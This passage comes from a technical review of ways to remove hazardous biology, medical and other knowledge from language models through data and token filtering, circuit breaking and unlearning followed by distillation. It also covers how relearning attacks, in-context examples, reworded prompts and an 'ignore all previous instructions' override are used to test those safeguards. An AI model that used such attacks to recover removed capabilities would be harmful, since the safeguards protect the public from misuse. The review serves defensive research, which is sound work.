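The test could have been harder in other respects. O'Brien and colleagues report a single learning rate for the attack, whereas Lee and colleagues tried ten and kept the best result at each point. Averaging over four runs also understates the danger, since an attacker would keep the most successful model. O'Brien and colleagues later found that raising the learning rate gradually at the start made the attack slightly more effective, which suggests that the main attack could have been stronger.

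The attack on the filtered models ran for 10,000 steps, more than three times as many as the longest earlier attack in the team's survey of comparable work. Step counts are an imperfect comparison because the number of examples per step varies. Tamirisa and colleagues used 500 steps of 128 examples, and Qi and colleagues used up to 1,000 steps of 64, which is up to 64,000 examples in each case. The attack on the filtered models used 160,000 examples, two and a half times as many, so it was the largest in the survey by both measures.

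O'Brien and colleagues distinguish tamper resistance from tamper robustness. They call a model resistant if it still performs below the unfiltered baseline after an attack, and they do not expect it to withstand unlimited training on good data. They also concede that 10,000 training steps isn't many in absolute terms, because anyone who can run a hundred could easily run several thousand more. Filtering is most useful against people who lack suitable texts to train on.

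Developers of biological foundation models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, already use the same approach. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for the genome model Evo 2 exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, and the open version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Filtering may protect these models less well. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes how fine-tuning them or probing their internal representations can get around the exclusion. Results from language models may not carry over, because viral sequences may resemble the remaining sequences more than virology papers resemble the rest of the web.

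### Adding circuit breaking to a filter

Filtering keeps a model from learning hazardous facts, while circuit breaking disrupts its processing of any text on the subject, whether or not the model has learned those facts. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also applied circuit breaking to their filtered models, with and without latent adversarial training.

Adding circuit breaking to filtering made up for the main weaknesses of filtering. It made the filtered models more resistant to worked examples in the prompt and to disturbances of their activations. It also stopped them from answering questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, which filtering alone could not do. On the other tests, the combined models performed about as well as models with only filtering.

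Adding circuit breaking to data filtering gave little extra protection against fine-tuning. The researchers say only that the combination "might offer slight improvements", which is consistent with how easily fine-tuning removes circuit breaking from an unfiltered model. Fine-tuning a model with both protections probably removes most of the circuit breaking and leaves only the filtering. No model, with any combination of defences, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with a passage in the prompt. Circuit breaking is therefore worth adding to a filtered model behind an interface, but its value in a released model depends on the attacker not fine-tuning it.

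### Teaching false biology

A model with the wrong facts might resist relearning even better than one that lacks the facts, because an attacker would have to correct the errors as well as fill the gaps. Earlier, Anthropic researchers had some success in changing a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents. O'Brien and colleagues tried the idea at a larger scale by having Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP forget set in two ways.

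For the weakly corrupted version, Claude replaced numbers, technical terms and the names of organisms and genes with wrong or invented ones, so that the text would look plausible to a non-expert. The strongly corrupted version kept the subject of each passage but replaced the information about it with school-level vocabulary about the parts of a cell. The sample passage in the instructions describes the anthrax bacterium as a "nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus". The researchers then mixed each version into the annealing data of a strongly filtered model.

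Neither version convincingly improved on filtering alone. The false documents seemed to slow relearning a little on the multiple-choice questions. Under the other attacks they made no difference or made things worse, and they often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. Since the documents contained no correct answers, the researchers suspect that reading biology-like text made the models familiar enough with the field to exploit clues in the questions. They also suspect that Claude's errors weren't consistent with one another. Claude rewrote each document separately, so two papers on the same virus could contradict each other.

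Despite this failure, false documents might work better if their errors were consistent with each other, and a test with fewer giveaways might show an effect that this one obscured. But writing a consistent false account of virology would take much more work than deleting the accurate documents, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the extra work would be worthwhile.

### Knowledge and tendencies

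Filtering worked for virology, but it doesn't work for everything a developer might want to remove. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model safe from the start, partly by filtering harmful and toxic text out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues tested two of the resulting 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on filtered data and one not. Both had later been trained to follow instructions. The attackers tried to make the models comply with harmful requests.

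The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and it was considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. Circuit breaking worked well on both. The models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that larger ones would behave the same way.

O'Brien and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. Knowledge of how a particular virus spreads between mammals is precise and comes from a few documents. If a developer removes them, a model has nowhere else to learn it. But a model needs no special facts to be rude or to agree to a request, because ordinary text contains many examples of both. Maini and colleagues suggested that a model may need to see harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this may be true of tendencies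 but doubt that it applies to facts. Their explanation remains a hypothesis, because no experiment has compared the two kinds of filtering in otherwise identical models. It does fit the available results, and it implies that document filtering suits subjects with a specialised literature.

### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Anthropic published a similar experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They put more effort into comparing classifiers than O'Brien and colleagues but, unlike them, did not test relearning.

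They built six kinds of classifier. The one that needed the least compute measured how densely a document mentioned names from a list of hazardous items. Another flagged a document if a language model specialised in hazardous text predicted it much better than a second language model did. The two most accurate relied on a written description of what counts as harmful. One was a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, and the other was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with the description in its prompt.

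No labelled documents were available, so the researchers generated some. They had Claude answer harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of Claude without refusal training answer questions from WMDP. They then tested how well each classifier could tell the two sets of answers apart, leaving out the list of names because it was meant to catch only some of the harmful material. They scored each classifier by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful documents that are flagged). Claude scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94.

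Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the small model scanned it instead. Chen and colleagues tested the small model alone, combined with the list of names, and followed by Claude. For each filter, they trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents in both.

Adding the names brought no consistent benefit. Adding Claude made the filter useless, and the filtered models scored slightly higher on WMDP than the unfiltered ones. The classifier that scored best on synthetic answers had failed on real documents. The researchers suggest that web pages differ too much from Claude's tidy answers, and that harm is easier to convey through labelled examples than to specify in a prompt. A test score alone is not a reliable basis for choosing a filter, since only a pretraining run revealed the problem.

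With the small classifier alone, at the threshold they preferred, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, each with a margin of 0.4 points. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction, measured from the 25 per cent that random guessing achieves:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

Filtering therefore removed a third of the above-chance performance. By the same measure, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42 to 46 per cent on the full set of biology questions and nearly all on the cloze questions. The comparison is loose, because Chen and colleagues covered more kinds of weapon, tuned their threshold to spare ordinary chemistry and biology, and do not disclose how much data they removed or how large the models were. Their unfiltered model also had little above-chance performance to remove. It scored 33.7 per cent, less than always choosing the longest answer scores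 on the biology questions, and the experiment used the original questions, which still contained the giveaways.

The result adds independent support from a commercial developer working with its own data. It shows that filtering can have a measurable effect without a significant loss on harmless tests, but it offers no evidence about durability. Chen and colleagues leave resistance to fine-tuning to future work and refer to O'Brien and colleagues for a first answer.

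### Missed documents and needless removals

Filters miss some hazardous documents and flag some harmless ones. On a test set of biology papers, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98.0 per cent of the hazardous documents (recall), and 58.3 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous (precision). When they added web documents labelled by Llama, recall was 98.2 per cent and precision fell to 44.0 per cent.

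The recall figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the labelled web documents all came from those the blocklist had already flagged and so could not reveal any it had missed. The figure in effect measures recall on scientific papers of the kind that supplied the blocklist's terms. A forum post that explains a technique in plain language, with at most one listed term, would pass without reaching the classifier. The team did not measure accuracy on the actual training corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They infer from the near-chance cloze scores that the filter missed little.

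That inference holds for the subjects WMDP covers. The blocklist, the exam questions and the attack data all come from the same collection of papers, so the filter was well matched to its test. A developer concerned about a hazard with no such collection would have to build one, and would find it harder to find out what the filter had missed.

The strict filter removed many harmless documents. It discarded about 35 million of the 410 million pretraining documents, or 8.42 per cent. The team also trained a model with a much more lenient filter, which removed a flagged document only if the classifier gave it a probability above 50 per cent of being hazardous. That filter removed 0.94 per cent of the documents. If the classifier is roughly accurate at that threshold, about eight in nine of the documents that the strict filter discarded were harmless.

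At the low threshold used for the weak filter, the classifier also mistakenly removed some harmless documents from the annealing data. They include an article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the Covid-19 pandemic, a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. These losses hardly matter because the web has plenty of similar writing. The removal of medical papers, such as one on infections and Crohn's disease and another on hepatitis B, is more concerning. These papers belong to the closest retain domain, and removing them leaves the model with less legitimate medical text to learn from.

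O'Brien and colleagues were surprised by how little these removals affected general benchmarks, and concluded that missing hazardous documents is a more common concern than removing harmless ones. They also acknowledged that deleting so much text may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't detect. Better classifiers should reduce both kinds of error. The team's results suggest this, because a version that used the classifier in both phases scored 25.7 per cent on the cloze questions, about the same as the versions that relied on the blocklist during pretraining.

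Even a better classifier would have to accept or reject each document as a whole. The blocklist counts terms without regard to length, so a long document is more likely to reach the threshold of two by chance. The classifier rejects even a long document if a single chunk looks suspicious. A more tolerant rule, such as the density measure that Chen and colleagues tried, would keep more long documents but could let through a short hazardous passage surrounded by enough harmless text. When a document contains both useful and hazardous sentences, changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

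## Removing individual hazardous tokens

A document filter can leave in enough text for a model to learn some of what the filter was meant to remove. GPT-2, for example, learned basic French from snippets in English documents. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained the model on about eight million web documents, 40 gigabytes of text, after removing pages that were not in English. A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the rest, or one part in 4,000. Some of the French phrases came with an English translation.

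GPT-2 could nevertheless translate when its prompt contained a few example pairs. On BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation, it scored 5 from English into French and 11.5 from French into English. Its score into French was slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent would achieve. Into English, the best system of the time that had learned without translated examples scored 33.5, but such systems typically learned from about 500 times as much French. Radford and colleagues attribute GPT-2's better score into English to its strong command of English, which suggests that a small amount of leaked data teaches a model more when it already has a related skill.

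Medical text is spread through the web in a similar way. Rathi and Radford measured how much of it appears in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Only about 23 per cent of the documents contained no medical tokens, and 37 per cent were more than one-tenth medical. The remaining 40 per cent or so contained some medical tokens, but no more than one-tenth. A document filter must either keep these documents or remove at least nine times as much other text along with the medical text. Their document classifier flagged 18 per cent of the documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical, so deleting them would remove as much other text as medical text.

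### Masking a token or replacing it

Token filtering keeps the document and stops the model from learning to predict the medical tokens in it. Rathi and Radford tested two versions. In loss masking, each token's contribution to the training loss is multiplied by a switch m_t,

L = −(1/T) Σ m_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where m_t is 0 if token t is medical and 1 otherwise. The model still reads the medical tokens but gets no reward for predicting them. The second version, removal, also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder, the same one every time, so the model never sees the original.

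In the sentence "Because she was taking warfarin, she skipped the rugby match", the word "warfarin" might be labelled as medical. Under loss masking, the model isn't trained to produce the word. But the word is still in its context when it predicts "skipped the rugby match", and it can predict better if it learns that people who take warfarin avoid contact sports. Over many documents, it may build up a useful internal representation of the drug. Under removal, it learns only that someone who was taking something skipped a match. However, removal also makes the surrounding text less coherent, so the model has less context for predicting the harmless words. Neither method hides medical information that the labels miss.

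### Labelling tokens cheaply

A token filter needs a label for every token in the corpus, but text does not come with such labels. Rathi and Radford obtained them from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's internal activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable topic. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, for example, one feature responds to health information in general and another to research on a single drug, Galafold.

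The researchers had one Claude model write a short description of each of about 16,000 features and another judge which descriptions were medical. They discarded features whose descriptions fitted poorly and kept 600. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features at four or more standard deviations above the mean. Requiring two features excludes words that merely touch on health, such as some terms from biochemistry. They then extended the label to any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this step until no new tokens qualified. The filter can therefore catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of only its last word.

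Running a nine-billion-parameter model over an entire training corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers used these labels to train a more efficient classifier on 8.2 million tokens. It combines two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. A linear classifier uses the activations of both to estimate the probability that a token is medical. Both directions matter because a word such as "virus" can be a medical or a computing term, and the context that shows which may come after it.

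A classifier built on a pair of models with 122 million parameters in total reached an F1 score of 0.880 on web documents. The same kind of classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the 395-million-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues used for their document filter, reached 0.812. The final version, with 448 million parameters, scored 0.894. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain errors. Training a model takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running it, so applying the final classifier would add about 8 per cent to the computation needed to train a 1.8-billion-parameter model, not counting the computation needed to build the classifier. The share would be much smaller for a larger model.

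### Models with and without medicine

Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on amounts of FineWeb-Edu text proportional to model size. At each size, they compared an unfiltered model with models trained using document filtering, loss masking or token removal. They measured medical ability by the loss on PubMed articles and checked for collateral damage using biology preprints and papers from other fields. Their definition of medicine covered diagnosis, treatment, human physiology and virology, but not general biology, psychology or public health.

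The researchers compared the two kinds of filter by varying how much each removed, from 3 to 50 per cent of all tokens, and training a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. For any given rise in medical loss, token filtering raised biology loss less than document filtering did. Token filtering is therefore the better choice on these two measures, although it still somewhat harms the model's performance in biology.

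The largest models were capable enough to take exams after the researchers trained them to answer multiple-choice questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did not do noticeably worse on subjects far from medicine. The differences between filters were less clear in the exam scores than in the models' loss, because document filtering had already brought some scores close to chance.

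The models differed more clearly on open-ended questions. One question was how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning. The document-filtered model gave raw meat and toxins in food as causes, which is muddled but on the right subject. The model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the model trained with removal described botulism as the formation of a new, larger cell. Claude Sonnet 4 graded answers to a set of common health questions, and token filtering cut their correctness by a factor of at least ten.

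### Compute slowdown

A gap in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so Rathi and Radford convert it into computing power. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute C_f reaches medical loss L_f, and an unfiltered model would need only compute C_b to reach the same loss. The compute slowdown is

S = C_f / C_b.

For example, let the medical loss of unfiltered models follow the invented curve L(C) = 4 × C^(−0.1), where the smallest model uses one unit of compute:

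| Compute | Medical loss of the unfiltered model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 |

If a filtered model uses 1,000 units of compute and ends with a medical loss of 3.18, an unfiltered model could have reached the same loss with 10 units. The slowdown is 1,000 / 10 = 100, so in effect 99 per cent of the filtered model's compute did not help it learn medicine.

For the real models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Compute in these experiments grew roughly with the square of model size, because larger models were also trained on more text. The document-filtered model therefore predicted medical articles about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters would, and the token-removal model did about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million.

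The second comparison is less certain than the first. An unfiltered model with 22 million parameters would be smaller than any in the main series, which starts at 61 million. Rathi and Radford estimated C_b from a line through the unfiltered models' results, and for removal they seem to have extended that line past the smallest model. The figure of 7,000 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

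The number is also large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute. On the invented curve, the slowdown S is the ratio of the filtered model's loss to the unfiltered model's loss, raised to the tenth power. A loss 1.4 times as high gives a slowdown of about 30, and a loss 2.4 times as high gives about 7,000.

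### Why the gap widens with size

The slowdown grew with model size for every kind of filter. All the models got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but the filtered ones improved more slowly. If the unfiltered loss falls in proportion to C^(−α) and the filtered loss in proportion to C^(−β), with β smaller than α, the slowdown grows in proportion to

C^(1 − β/α).

For example, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, a hundred times more compute makes the slowdown ten times larger. If the two exponents were equal, the slowdown would be the same at every size.

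The exponents probably differ because a larger training run gives the unfiltered model more medical text and more capacity to absorb its details. The filtered model's additional text contains hardly any medicine, so it improves on medical articles mainly by getting better at English and general science. It also learns from medical text the filter missed, and the amount of missed text grows with the corpus. This would explain why the slowdown grew less under document filtering, which misses more.

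The trend may not continue indefinitely. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful supplied in the prompt. Filtering would then become less effective again for large models.

Filtering also has to start early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, delaying loss masking until 40 per cent of the way through training made it around ten times less effective. Filtering only the last part of the corpus would therefore be a poor way to save money.

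### From slowdown to recovery cost

A 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't mean that an attacker must repeat a large part of pretraining, because the measure counts compute spent on general web text. Medicine is a small share of that text, and an attacker can train on medicine alone. The comparison with a 22-million-parameter model is also a misleading guide to the attacker's effort, because a model that small is bad at everything. The filtered model knows grammar, biology and statistics and lacks only the medical content, so it can learn that content quickly.

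Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their models on PubMed articles until each matched the medical loss of the unfiltered model of the same size. They chose the learning rate that reached that loss fastest. For comparison, they applied RMU to unfiltered models. Glarou and Jaggi later built their own version of token removal and ran a similar test at sizes up to 1.03 billion parameters, but applied RMU to a document-filtered model. The table shows both sets of results at the largest size tested.

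| Method | Compute slowdown (1.8 billion parameters) | Relearning tokens, as a multiple of RMU (1.8 billion) | Relearning tokens in the later test (1.03 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | not reported | 1 | 150,000 (on top of document filtering) |
| Document filtering | about 30 | 1.5 | 100,000 |
| Loss masking | not reported | 3 | not tested |
| Removal | over 7,000 | 13 | 230,000 |

In the first experiment, token removal had more than 200 times the slowdown of document filtering but took only about nine times as many tokens to reverse. In the second, it took little more than twice as many. The 230,000 tokens amount to about six training steps, or roughly 0.001 per cent of the text used in pretraining. Removal lasted longer than document filtering in both tests, but by different amounts. Glarou and Jaggi used a different optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights in response to errors,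 and their document filter was strict, which may have narrowed the gap.

A token-filtered model can, however, match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed before it recovers the same medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi also measured their 521-million-parameter models' loss on the correct answers to medical questions. Before relearning, the token-filtered model's loss on these answers was 2.64 higher than the unfiltered model's. After 180,000 tokens, its PubMed loss had caught up, but its loss on the answers was still 2.34 higher. Early fine-tuning probably teaches a model the vocabulary and style of medical articles, and the facts take longer. Estimates based on article loss may therefore understate how much fine-tuning an attacker needs to get correct answers.

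A model's loss before fine-tuning is a poor guide to how well it will resist relearning, as the RMU results show. After RMU, the largest model's medical loss was about three times that of the removal model, so it seemed to know much less medicine. But its loss fell steeply within a couple of steps of fine-tuning, while the filtered models improved gradually. With every method, larger models needed less relearning as a share of their pretraining, but the decline was steepest for RMU. If that trend continues, filtering's advantage over RMU will be greater in larger models.

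Document filtering has a 1.5-fold advantage over RMU, far smaller than the more than tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues estimated for their filter over the best post-training methods. They removed a narrower subject, compared their filter with circuit breaking, and judged recovery by exam questions instead of loss, any of which could contribute to the gap. Medicine is so widespread on the web that a document filter probably misses more of it than it would of hazardous virology.

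### Bad labels and strict thresholds

All these results depend on a good classifier, and a developer may not have one for every hazard. To simulate a worse classifier, Rathi and Radford took their best one and reversed a random share r of its decisions. If the original accuracy is a, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

The classifier's accuracy was 0.89, so reversing one decision in ten raises its error rate from 11 to about 19 per cent. In models of up to 521 million parameters, the first few additional errors sharply reduced the slowdown from filtering, and further errors made little difference. The added errors were random, which leaves a thin sample of the whole subject in the training data. Real classifiers tend to make systematic errors, such as missing one branch of medicine entirely, and the experiment doesn't show how much harm those would do. According to earlier work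 that Glarou and Jaggi cite, adding removable modules to the network may tolerate imperfect labels better than filtering does.

A developer with a weak classifier can still choose to remove too much rather than too little, as O'Brien and colleagues did. At the threshold with the best F1 score, Glarou and Jaggi's document classifier would have left 15 per cent of medical documents in the corpus. They chose a stricter setting that removed 99 per cent of medical documents, but only 45 per cent of what it removed was medical.

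Rathi and Radford found that such strict filtering works if the model is large enough. An aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some of the text on every other subject, and a larger model can learn those subjects from what is left. With enough compute, the strictly filtered models came closer to having high loss on medical text and low loss on everything else. They still performed worse on all subjects than models of the same size trained with a more lenient filter, so a developer with poor labels needs a bigger training run to make up for them. This is harder for a developer who is short of text rather than compute.

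A token classifier can be trained without precise labels for individual tokens. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or whole documents, then trained the classifier with each token given the label of its passage. The resulting filters were only slightly worse than the one based on autoencoder features, although the difference grew with model size. This method is useful for hazards such as virology, where the features of a small open model may be too coarse to isolate the dangerous part of the subject.

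Filtering is harder when no available model understands the subject well enough to label it. In these experiments, the models that supplied the labels were far more capable than the ones being trained, but the developer of a frontier model has no such advantage. Rathi and Radford simulated this situation by training a weak classifier on a 13-million-parameter pair of language models and using its labels to train their strongest classifier. The strong token classifier outperformed the weak one, but when they repeated the experiment with document classifiers, the strong classifier did worse than the weak one. One possible reason is that a document yields hundreds of token labels, whose errors may partly cancel out, but only one document label.

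## Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering depends on good labels for the whole corpus, whereas unlearning needs very few labels but leaves the capability in the weights. Lee and colleagues propose Unlearn-and-Distill, which also needs few labels but discards the old weights. It applies unlearning to a trained model, then trains a new model with random starting weights to imitate the unlearned one. The developer releases only the new model.

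### What the student learns from

In distillation, the target at each position is the teacher's whole probability distribution over the vocabulary, not just the token that actually comes next. The student minimises the forward KL divergence

KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities that teacher and student give to it. The result is zero only if the two distributions match. Because p_T(v) weights each term, the loss is largest when the student gives a low probability to a token that the teacher rates as likely.

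Lee and colleagues distilled on the same text mixtures they had used for pretraining, so the student in the language experiment was trained on as much Korean as English. But after maximum entropy unlearning, the teacher gave all tokens almost equal probability on Korean text, and the student could match those predictions without learning which Korean word was right. The teacher's predictions on English text were still good, so the student learned English from them. The developer doesn't have to find the Korean documents in the corpus, because the student learns almost no Korean from the teacher's predictions on them.

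The teacher's weights affect the student only through these predictions. Suppose two teachers give identical predictions on the distillation text, but one has hidden knowledge of Korean and the other never learned any. Their students would be identical if they started with the same weights and trained on the same text in the same order. A student that starts with random weights has no hidden Korean to retain, unlike the original model that Lee and colleagues trained to imitate an oracle.

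This argument covers only knowledge that doesn't affect the teacher's predictions, and a teacher can score badly while its predictions still contain useful information. Gradient difference, for example, pushes the probability of the correct Korean token far below chance. If the teacher gives the correct token a distinctively low probability, its predictions reveal which token is correct. A uniform distribution doesn't reveal this, so maximum entropy looks safer in principle.

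### How quickly the students relearn

Lee and colleagues distilled teachers unlearned with gradient difference, maximum entropy and RMU, in both the Korean and the arithmetic settings. They then attacked every student with the same relearning runs used on the oracle. All six students regained the forget domain more slowly than their teachers, both on average over learning rates and under the most successful attack at each point. In some cases the student's relearning curve came close to the oracle's.

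Students distilled from gradient difference teachers also resisted relearning better than their teachers, so any information in the teachers' distorted predictions didn't cancel the benefit of starting with a fresh model. The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic, where the student resisted relearning better than its teacher but was further from the oracle than the other students.

These experiments give the most direct evidence that a fresh student does not inherit its teacher's hidden capabilities, but the models were small, and each student had the same architecture as its teacher. A student may also relearn slowly because it is poor at everything and so slow to learn anything new. The comparison with the oracle is therefore fair only if the student has kept its other abilities, which depends on the teacher.

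### Good and bad teachers

For arithmetic, RMU produced a poor teacher. It got 62 per cent of addition and subtraction problems right and still solved 6.8 per cent of multiplication and division problems. The maximum entropy teacher got 80 per cent of addition and subtraction problems right and 1.3 per cent of multiplication and division problems.

A student trained to copy the RMU teacher inherits both faults. It learns from wrong predictions about addition, which limits how good it can become. It also learns from predictions about multiplication that sometimes favour the correct product, which teaches it some multiplication. RMU is more prone to this than maximum entropy because it sets no target for the predictions themselves.

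A teacher's quality is only loosely linked to its student's durability. In the language experiment, too, RMU had the worst balance between removing Korean and preserving English. At the gentlest of its eight settings, English loss rose from 4.9 to 5.5 while Korean loss reached only 7.3. At the strongest, English loss was 9.9 and Korean loss 11.3. Maximum entropy had raised Korean loss further than that and hardly affected English. Yet Lee and colleagues describe only the arithmetic student as disappointing, and conclude that the effectiveness of distillation "can depend" on the teacher's balance.

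*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) provides a second test of this idea, using a teacher that hasn't gone through unlearning. The teacher is the original model with an added instruction, such as to answer as if it had never known about the Harry Potter books. The student is the same model without the instruction, and training adjusts its weights until it responds as though the instruction were there.

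The training signal is narrow. At the first position of the answer, the method takes the 1,000 tokens that the teacher scores highest and minimises

Σ h(g_S(v) − g_T(v)),

where g_S(v) and g_T(v) are the student's and teacher's raw scores for token v before conversion to probabilities. The function h is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of a small gap but only in proportion to a large one, so a few extreme scores can't dominate. For the Harry Potter experiment, the training set was 100 questions about the books and a similar number on other subjects, about 2,200 tokens in all.

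On 500 questions about the books, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 40.0 to 6.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. An instruction to ignore all previous instructions raised the prompted teacher's score from 4.5 to 37.6, but raised the student's only from 6.0 to 7.3, because the student had no instruction to override. With Zephyr-7B, another open-weight model, the method cut accuracy on WMDP biology questions from 63.7 to 29.4 per cent.

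Zhong and colleagues then tried other teachers in place of the prompted one. One was a model that had lost much of its general ability through gradient ascent. Another setup averaged the scores of three teachers, one made with gradient ascent, one with negative preference optimisation (an unlearning method that trains a model to disfavour the forbidden answers) and one with a prompt. The table shows how much the students' answers overlapped with the correct ones. The Harry Potter figures come from a smaller set of 100 questions.

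| Teacher | Student's score on Harry Potter (lower is better) | Student's score on other subjects (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.1 | 84.3 |
| One prompted model | 4.3 | 78.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 17.4 | 42.9 |
| Gradient ascent, for Harry Potter questions only | 18.0 | 77.8 |
| Gradient ascent, preference optimisation and prompted model | 7.9 | 58.6 |
| Three differently prompted models | 8.3 | 81.0 |

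The student of the gradient ascent model lost half of its score on other subjects and forgot less about Harry Potter than the student of the prompted model. When the student copied the gradient ascent model only on Harry Potter questions, it kept most of its performance on other subjects, but the forgetting did not improve, although the paper's text says it did. Adding more teachers didn't help either, probably because their preferred answers conflicted. A useful teacher therefore has to behave in one consistent way on the forget domain and normally everywhere else, and maximizing its loss on forbidden text achieves neither.

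The teacher's prompt has to specify which questions not to answer. When the teacher was instructed to answer no questions at all, the student's score on other subjects fell to 50.5, and its score on Harry Potter was 15.7, worse than with the targeted prompt.

*DUET* provides evidence about teachers but not about durability. The student starts from weights that contain the forbidden knowledge, and training mainly changes how it begins an answer, so the student fits the description of a suppressed model. Zhong and colleagues tested hostile prompts but not relearning. When questions were reworded as academic research or fan fiction, the student gave the forbidden information in 36 per cent of attempts, slightly less often than models trained with three other unlearning methods.

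Other recent methods also distil back into the original weights. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses two auxiliary models to adjust the original model's predictions as it runs, then trains the original model to reproduce the adjusted predictions without the auxiliary models. In *SHRED* (2026), a model learns from an edited version of its own predictions. After a relearning attack, the model's score on the forgotten material rose by 0.15, compared with 0.67 for RMU. Distillation into old weights can therefore resist relearning better than ordinary unlearning, but RMU is a weak baseline, and the oracle-matching experiment suggests that much of the knowledge remains.

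### Damaging the old weights

Training a fresh student costs about as much as pretraining. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, each student took as many training steps as the model it replaced. They therefore looked for a compromise between keeping the old weights and discarding them entirely. Their second method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation from the undamaged version. The damaged weights are

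θ_perturbed = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN,

where θ_suppressed stands for the weights after unlearning and N for random numbers of the kind used to initialise a new network. The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, controls how far the old weights shrink, and β sets the scale of the noise that replaces them. If α is 0, nothing changes. If α and β are both 1, the student starts from scratch, as in Unlearn-and-Distill.

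For example, with the values α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 that Lee and colleagues used for their main comparisons, a weight of 0.50 and a random number of 0.30 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.218. Almost all of the change comes from shrinking the old weight, and the noise adds only 0.018. In their experiments, too, changing α had a large effect on resistance to relearning, while β mattered little except when α was very small. Shrinking the weights without any noise also worked.

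After the damage, distillation continues until the student reaches at least 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the retain domain, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once. More damage takes longer to repair, so α also determines the cost. To compare the two, Lee and colleagues define robustness as

R = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned),

where each P is performance on the forget domain after relearning. A value of 0 means no improvement on plain unlearning, and 1 means the model resists as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data. Suppose relearning restores an unlearned model to 80 per cent accuracy in multiplication and a filtered model to 30 per cent. A student that reaches 40 per cent would then have a robustness of (40 − 80) / (30 − 80) = 0.8.

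In the language experiment, robustness rose roughly in line with the number of training steps, and even α = 0.2 noticeably helped. In arithmetic, robustness improved meaningfully only at α = 0.55 or above. UNDO also resisted attacks of every length better than RepNoise, sharpness-aware minimisation and the plain unlearning methods. According to the paper, UNDO at its strongest setting matches the robustness of perfect filtering while using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute and requiring labels for 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

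The compute figure is a ratio of training steps, but a distillation step takes more computation than an ordinary one because the teacher must also process every token. A teacher as large as the student adds about a third, so UNDO would use about 80 to 107 per cent of the computation that filtering needs. The comparison also leaves out the original pretraining run. A developer who wants only the narrow model would need one run with filtering, but a full run and most of another with UNDO.

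The method makes more economic sense for a developer who needs the unrestricted model anyway, perhaps for approved users, or who already plans to distil it. Many developers train small models on the predictions of large ones because small models are cheaper to run. Lee and colleagues point out that such a developer only has to add a very inexpensive unlearning step before the distillation. Their experiments don't cover this case exactly, because their student models were as large as the teachers.

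The reduction in labels needed is more substantial. In the language experiment, unlearning took only 100 steps of four text sequences each, and distillation needed no labels.

### The test on hazardous knowledge

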